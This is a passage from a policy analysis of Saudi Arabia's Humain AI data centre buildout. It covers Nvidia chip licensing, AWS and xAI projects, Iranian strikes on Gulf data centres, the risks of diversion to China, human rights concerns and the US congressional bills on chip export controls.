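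Humain launched an AI cloud on Nvidia's B300 chips at about the same time. The company said Saudi government bodies and businesses were already using it, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle*. Humain again did not say how large the cloud was.

#### The October Nvidia expansion

Most of the 84 MW that Humain announced in October was planned for 2027. Deployment of the first 14 MW, using B300 chips, was due to begin in the last quarter of 2026. The other 70 MW would use Vera Rubin chips, with 50 MW going to an unnamed American customer by June 2027 and 20 MW to Humain's own cloud a month or two later. Both Rubin projects still depended on final agreements.

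The 27,000 chips are probably additional to the roughly 18,000 GB300s planned for the first cluster, because they are B300s, a different product. However, Humain may have replaced some of the GB300s with B300s, and EconoTimes noted that the company did not say whether the 27,000 chips count towards its earlier targets.

If Humain buys both sets, it will have about 45,000 Nvidia chips, more than its limit of 35,000. The excess would be larger in practice, because a Rubin chip is faster than a GB300 and Humain's AMD chips also count towards the limit.

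This does not prove that Humain has a second licence. The American customer's 50 MW would hold about 15,000 Rubin chips, and if that customer gets its own licence, Humain's total falls to about 30,000 before any adjustment for speed. Both sets might also fit within the limit if the limit is measured in modules.

#### AWS and xAI

The AWS project has become more definite, and its first stage is much smaller than the announced maximum of 150,000 chips. AWS will provide up to 50 MW in the Riyadh "AI Zone" by 2028, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026). At 3.1 kilowatts per chip, that is enough for about 16,000 chips, or 11% of the maximum. Trainium chips may use less power, so the number could be higher. Rijo (2026), in *AWS commits $5.3 billion, 50MW capacity to Saudi AI Zone by 2028*, reported that AWS would open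 its first Saudi cloud region, a group of data centres for general computing, in December 2026.

There is less sign of progress on the xAI data centre, and it is unclear whether anyone has started building even the 50 MW first phase. Humain invested $3 billion in xAI in February 2026, before xAI merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX, but the investment did not buy any data centre capacity in Saudi Arabia. It may prove very profitable, and Amin called it "a home run" in Semafor's *Saudi AI firm HUMAIN to launch giant global VC fund this year*. The sum is larger than Aramco's cash contribution to Humain for the whole year.

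#### Sites under construction or out to tender

Humain and DataVolt have begun work at Oxagon, Neom's industrial city on the Red Sea coast. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reported that they were building the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus. Eastmoney's *HUMAIN与DataVolt扩大合作 启动沙特AI数据中心建设* (2026) gave 2028 as the expected start of service, while Nexithon Technologies expected capacity to arrive in stages from late 2027. Nebius, an AI cloud company, may take up to half of the first 100 MW under an agreement that Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus* described as a preliminary framework.

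Other projects are at an earlier stage, or less has been disclosed about their progress. Humain has expanded its data centre contract with Al Moammar Information Systems, a Saudi technology contractor, from 50 MW to 250 MW, at a value of more than $2.3 billion. In October 2026 Humain invited bids for another 100 MW site in Riyadh, with an option to double it. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) estimated the construction contract at $1 billion. Humain has also chosen a contractor for the basic infrastructure of a 6 GW campus, according to MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026). The contractor is joining at an early stage, when the design is usually not yet final.

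These contracts make Humain's plans more credible than they were in November 2025. However, most of the capacity is planned to open in 2027 or later, and a building contract does not guarantee chips or customers. Nexithon Technologies similarly argued that Nebius's 50 MW would show that one large customer is willing to pay, but not that others will fill a 1 GW grid connection.

### The war with Iran

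The Iran war gave data centre companies a new reason to hesitate about building in the Gulf. Fortune (2026) reported that in early March 2026, Iranian drones struck two AWS data centres in the UAE, and another landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS said the attacks caused structural damage and disrupted its power supply. *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) described concern about the safety of data centres across the region. There is no known report of a strike on a Saudi data centre.

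Soliman argued that the Gulf's plans would survive because its capital, energy and location had not changed. He concluded that defending data centres was feasible, citing figures showing that Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones by 6 May, of which about 94–95% did not hit anything. By the same figures, 403 missiles and drones got through, and a handful of them damaged three AWS sites. Even if a country intercepts most attacks, a customer may be unwilling to depend on a single building there.

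Saudi building plans do not appear to have shrunk. Humain said in September 2026 that its timeline was on track, and since the strikes it has started work at Oxagon, sought bids in Riyadh and raised its 2030 target. The war may have affected Humain in less visible ways. Soliman acknowledged that Gulf governments had less money to spare and that some American cloud companies were waiting to see how the conflict ended. He also recommended spreading capacity across several sites, with backup power and air defences, so that no single attack could disable too much. Humain's many plots would allow this, but a 6 GW campus would put a large share of its computing in one place.

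## Are the chips secure, and should an autocracy host them?

Critics of the chip sales mainly fear that China will use the chips and that the chips will strengthen an authoritarian government in Riyadh. Most of the public evidence concerns China, and it suggests that Chinese customers renting Humain's chips remotely are a bigger risk than smuggling.

### Smuggling

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reported that Huang said this happened after Nvidia had sold the chips to the manufacturers that build them into complete systems. He did not believe that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it expected to divert them. But the company was still investigating firms linked to Megaspeed, a customer based in Singapore,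 including affiliates that it had learned about only through recent reporting.

It is unclear whether any smuggling case has involved Saudi Arabia. Senators were mainly worried about Southeast Asia. In his opening statement, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott named Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand but did not mention the Gulf (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). This is weak reassurance about Saudi Arabia, because Humain had received its first Blackwell chips only a year earlier and BIS keeps licensing information confidential.

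Humain looks like a poor route for smugglers. It buys chips for a few large data centres that it runs with American partners, whereas smugglers prefer chains of small intermediaries. The Saudi government would also risk all its future licences if it let chips go missing. But the same government owns Humain and decides which foreign inspectors enter the country.

Inspectors can detect missing chips with an end-use check, visiting the buyer's site and comparing the hardware there with the shipping records. The check only establishes what was there on the day of the visit. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would count "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one acceptable safeguard. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objected that a buyer who knows when the auditors are coming can prepare for them, and argued for inspections that are random or at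 very short notice. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but the point is sound, and nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for the same reason.

Location verification can check where a chip is between inspectors' visits. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Riyadh within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 km of it, and the nearest part of China is about 3,000 km away. However, a slow reply may only mean a congested network, and a chip that someone has switched off does not reply, so in both cases an inspector still has to check in person.

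Nvidia has its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, which helps verify the identity and location of chips. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that it would require "neocloud" customers outside the United States to use it, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Neoclouds specialise in renting out AI chips. Humain fits that description, but it is unclear whether Nvidia counts it as one. Huang told the senators that some customers and countries might not accept the software.

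### Renting chips from abroad

A Chinese company could train a model on Humain's chips without moving them from their licensed locations, so neither an audit nor a location check would reveal anything wrong.

US export rules mainly govern chip shipments and are less clear about the use of chips over a network. In May 2025 BIS issued guidance on the possible consequences of allowing American chips to be used to train or run Chinese AI models, as TelecomTV's *What’s up with… Humain, Tareq Amin, US chip vendors, Deutsche Telekom* reported. Humain's unpublished licence terms probably set firmer limits, as the UAE's did.

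Humain's own promises are also mostly private. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said in October 2025 that the company had given American officials detailed guarantees, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025). He disclosed one, a pledge not to buy equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. It is unclear whether the others restrict Chinese customers.

Even a strict ban would be hard to enforce, because a Chinese company can rent through a foreign subsidiary or a reseller. Nebius, the cloud company that may take part of the Oxagon site, would rent the chips to customers that Humain may never deal with. When asked about the same problem at Nvidia, Huang said the final users were "not my customers" and that identifying them was "a real problem for the world".

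Some abuses are easier to catch because they require so many chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips for weeks, and a contract that big should prompt Humain to ask who is paying. A Chinese company that only wanted to run a finished model for its users could spread the work over many small accounts, which would be much harder to notice.

Supporters of the sales argue that chips in the Gulf can be safer than chips elsewhere if American companies run them. The Middle East Institute memo described the Gulf as a secure environment, approved by the US government, from which American companies could serve Asia and Africa. The argument is reasonable for data centres run by a company like Amazon, because US authorities can punish the company at home if it breaks the rules. It is weaker for the cloud that Humain runs itself, because Washington's main sanction there is to refuse the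 next licence.

### Saudi ties to China

Saudi Arabia has agreements with China on transferring defence technology, and some Saudi companies openly use Chinese AI. Kahn (2025), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang earnings call namechecked Saudi AI company Humain*, gave the example of the oil company Aramco, which had been vocal about using models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

Aramco's choice of models matters more now than it did then, because Aramco has owned 49% of Humain since November 2026. Anyone can download a DeepSeek model and run it on their own machines, so using one does not in itself send chips or data to China. But if Aramco ran one on Humain's Nvidia chips, it would be doing roughly what the BIS guidance of May 2025 warned about.

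Humain gave up little by pledging not to buy Huawei's AI chips, because Washington was already pressing companies to avoid them. Fortune (2025) quoted a Commerce Department announcement that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls. TelecomTV quoted milder language, in which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security only alerted industry to the "risks" of using them. The pledge adds more if it also covers networking and storage equipment.

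Security measures at a data centre do not cover the rest of the country. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy Albright Stonebridge Group, told Axios' *AI+* (2025) that Saudi Arabia and the UAE both rely on telecoms infrastructure built by Huawei and other Chinese firms. Encryption can protect the content of traffic to and from a data centre, but it does not hide how much data is moving or where it goes, and it cannot keep a network running if the equipment supplier disrupts it.

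The Biden administration persuaded the UAE's G42 to sell its stakes in Chinese technology firms and take Huawei chips out of its data centres (Powers, *Nvidia in the Gulf*, 2026). But another Emirati state-owned vehicle took over G42's stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the UAE kept working with China on 5G networks, drones and military technology. The United States still gave the UAE its new status in July 2026. Washington seems willing to accept a Gulf state's links with China if it trusts the company that holds the chips.

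### Would China take the market?

The Trump administration argues that if American companies do not supply the Gulf, Chinese companies will. Axios described the Saudi deals as part of a strategic effort to have the region adopt American technology instead of Chinese AI. According to the Middle East Institute memo, the United States also needs data centres in friendly countries if it is to have more total computing power than China.

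The argument that Saudi Arabia would otherwise buy from China was weak for chips in 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the US Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all of them would go to customers in China. Humain alone planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years. Huawei has probably increased production since, but Chinese companies still want American chips. In the six months from December 2025, US companies applied to ship more than 3.4 million chips to Chinese groups such as Alibaba and Tencent, according to Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026). If China's largest technology companies cannot get enough good chips at home, Chinese chipmakers are unlikely to have hundreds of thousands to spare for Riyadh.

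China could still supply smaller systems, and it may be able to export more before Humain finishes building in the 2030s. It is already a serious competitor in cloud services and AI models, which it can provide without exporting chips. Supplying American chips does not end that competition, because DeepSeek's models also run on them.

A better commercial argument for the sales concerns electricity. Triolo expected shortages to hold back data centres in the United States for three to five years, and saw the Middle East as a way to bridge the gap. This is a reason to build in the Gulf even if China has nothing to sell there, but it does not settle how strict Washington's conditions should be. The United States can probably demand tougher ones without losing the customer, because Saudi Arabia has few other places to buy chips in such quantities.

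### Who gains leverage?

Washington's leverage over Humain comes mostly from future sales. It cannot easily take back chips Humain has already installed, and those will keep working if relations worsen. But AI chips age quickly, and Humain needs many more than it has. If Washington blocked new sales in 2027, most of Humain's expansion would stop. Blocking them might matter less by 2035 if Humain had already built several gigawatts of capacity or found another supplier.

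Riyadh's leverage would grow with the amount of American work done in Saudi data centres. It could threaten to raise electricity prices, delay permits or, in a severe crisis, seize a site. Such a threat would have little effect today because Humain has so little capacity in service. But Humain aims to supply 6% of the world's AI computing by 2034, Kahn reported. If a few American companies came to rely on that capacity, they would have a strong reason to lobby for good relations with Saudi Arabia.

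Saudi money may be a more immediate source of influence. Powers argued that Gulf rulers finance American technology companies partly so that the United States will protect their hold on power, and called the spending "AI investment qua protection money". The timing fits this argument, since Humain's chip authorisation came within a day of the defence agreement and the promise of F-35s. But Saudi Arabia bought American weapons and invested in American companies long before Humain existed, so AI probably adds to an old bargain. Powers also thought the Iran war had shown the limits of that bargain, because the United States could not shield its Gulf partners from Iranian attacks.

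The balance favours Washington for now. The safest way to preserve that would be to license chips in instalments and for American companies to maintain enough spare capacity elsewhere to withstand the loss of a Saudi site.

### Repression and state control

Bronson expected human rights to remain a source of trouble between the two countries. The best-known case is the murder of Jamal Khashoggi, a Saudi journalist who wrote for the Washington Post. US intelligence agencies concluded in a report released in 2021 that the crown prince had approved the operation to capture or kill him. The crown prince denies ordering it. Bronson also warned that AI projects could divert large amounts of energy from the local population.

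The kingdom has used technology companies against its critics before. In 2022 a US jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as a Saudi agent, in a case about private information on users who had criticised the government. AI would make this kind of surveillance cheaper, because a language model could pick out the messages that mention a protest and the police would not need a large staff to read millions of them.

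Refusing to sell Humain tens of thousands of chips would not prevent the Saudi government from monitoring its population of about 35 million. The government could do that with far fewer chips, using models that anyone can download. The larger quantity matters more for two other things.

One is the power to build and shape AI systems that many people use. According to Kahn, Humain's Arabic language model, ALAM, is designed to avoid politically sensitive topics. If Humain becomes the main supplier of Arabic AI, people outside the kingdom may get answers that fit Saudi limits on political speech.

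Hosting also gives Saudi Arabia physical control over what foreign companies store there. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. Powers wrote that OpenAI was already serving its open models from Saudi data centres, which creates no risk of theft because anyone can download them. Elon Musk's xAI planned to train private models there, which would put their weights, along with customers' data, on machines under Saudi jurisdiction. Encryption and strict access rules can reduce the danger.

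Supporters can reply that American companies will operate or use much of the capacity. An American customer, for example, is due to get about 60% of the Nvidia expansion announced in October 2026 and can refuse to do surveillance work. But part of the rest will go to Humain's own cloud, which Saudi government bodies already use, and the presence of American companies elsewhere in a data centre does not restrain what the state does with that cloud.

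They can also reply that engagement brings conditions that a Chinese supplier would be less likely to impose. So far the known conditions concern security and reporting. The public terms of the memorandum mention neither human rights nor AI safety. BIS could use future licences to ban certain uses, such as tracking dissidents, or to require safety tests for powerful models that Humain trains, but there is no public sign that it has done either.

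### Congress takes up chip controls

The debate in Congress has been mostly about China, but the resulting bills would affect Saudi Arabia too. Three of them are close to becoming law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

| Bill | Main provisions | Likely effect on Humain |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bars sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; targets Chinese remote access to chips abroad; gives Congress 30 days to block some other licences | Tighter checks on customers |
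| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or inventory monitoring of advanced chips sent abroad | Direct, since it covers exported chips generally |
| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment to China | Indirect |

Senator Jim Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defence bill in July 2026 (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Beijing objected to the plan to add all three measures and called the American curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the Asian provisions of the two versions. A proposed Senate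 amendment in November contained both a tracking requirement and an export ban (Mollenkamp, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*, 2026).

Scott was the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed. He first signalled support on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026), and Faisal reported that congressional leaders might release the final text within days. Late changes are possible. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, had a similar measure removed from the defence bill.

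The remote-access clause could matter most to Humain, because it would put into law a restriction that now depends on unpublished licences. The 30-day review probably applies only to countries of concern, and so not to Saudi Arabia. If the final text covers licences more widely, Congress would gain a say over Humain's chips. Tracking would come more slowly, because the version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026, which Rehman quoted, gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require it.

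Washington's approval of chip sales to China complicates the argument about Saudi Arabia. Arab News, citing the Financial Times, reported that records released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 19 November 2026 show that BIS approved 879,868 chips for Chinese companies, including some that the Pentagon believed had links to the Chinese military. That is 25 times Humain's allotment. The chips are less advanced than the GB300, but even if one GB300 did the work of ten of them, they would provide about two and a half times as much computing power as Humain's allotment. Not all of these chips reached China, and Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200, the most advanced chip that Washington licenses for sale there. Still, leakage from Saudi Arabia seems unlikely to be China's main source of American computing power while BIS approves direct sales on this scale.

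### The upheaval at Nvidia

Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026, while congressional committees were seeking his testimony on national security and possible chip diversion. The board reinstated him on 23 November. Huamani and Madhani (2026) reported in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* that Trump had called for his return and took credit for it.

During the gap, two analysts considered what his departure would mean for the Gulf. Mohammed Soliman said in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) that the deals with Humain and G42 rested on agreements between governments and would survive but lose some momentum. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace expected Nvidia to honour its contracts, focus more on compliance and announce fewer new deals.

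Huang's return reverses the loss of momentum, but Nvidia still faces pressure to tighten compliance. It has formed a board committee on national security and export controls and is looking for a chief compliance officer. Trump said the company should continue its internal investigation into export compliance, according to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026). Nvidia may therefore ask Humain more questions about who uses the chips it supplies.

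The Commerce Department, not Nvidia, decides who gets a licence, and the inquiry has now reached the department. The Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Officials who expect to defend their decisions before Congress may take longer over the next Saudi application, even though no one has accused Humain of diverting chips.
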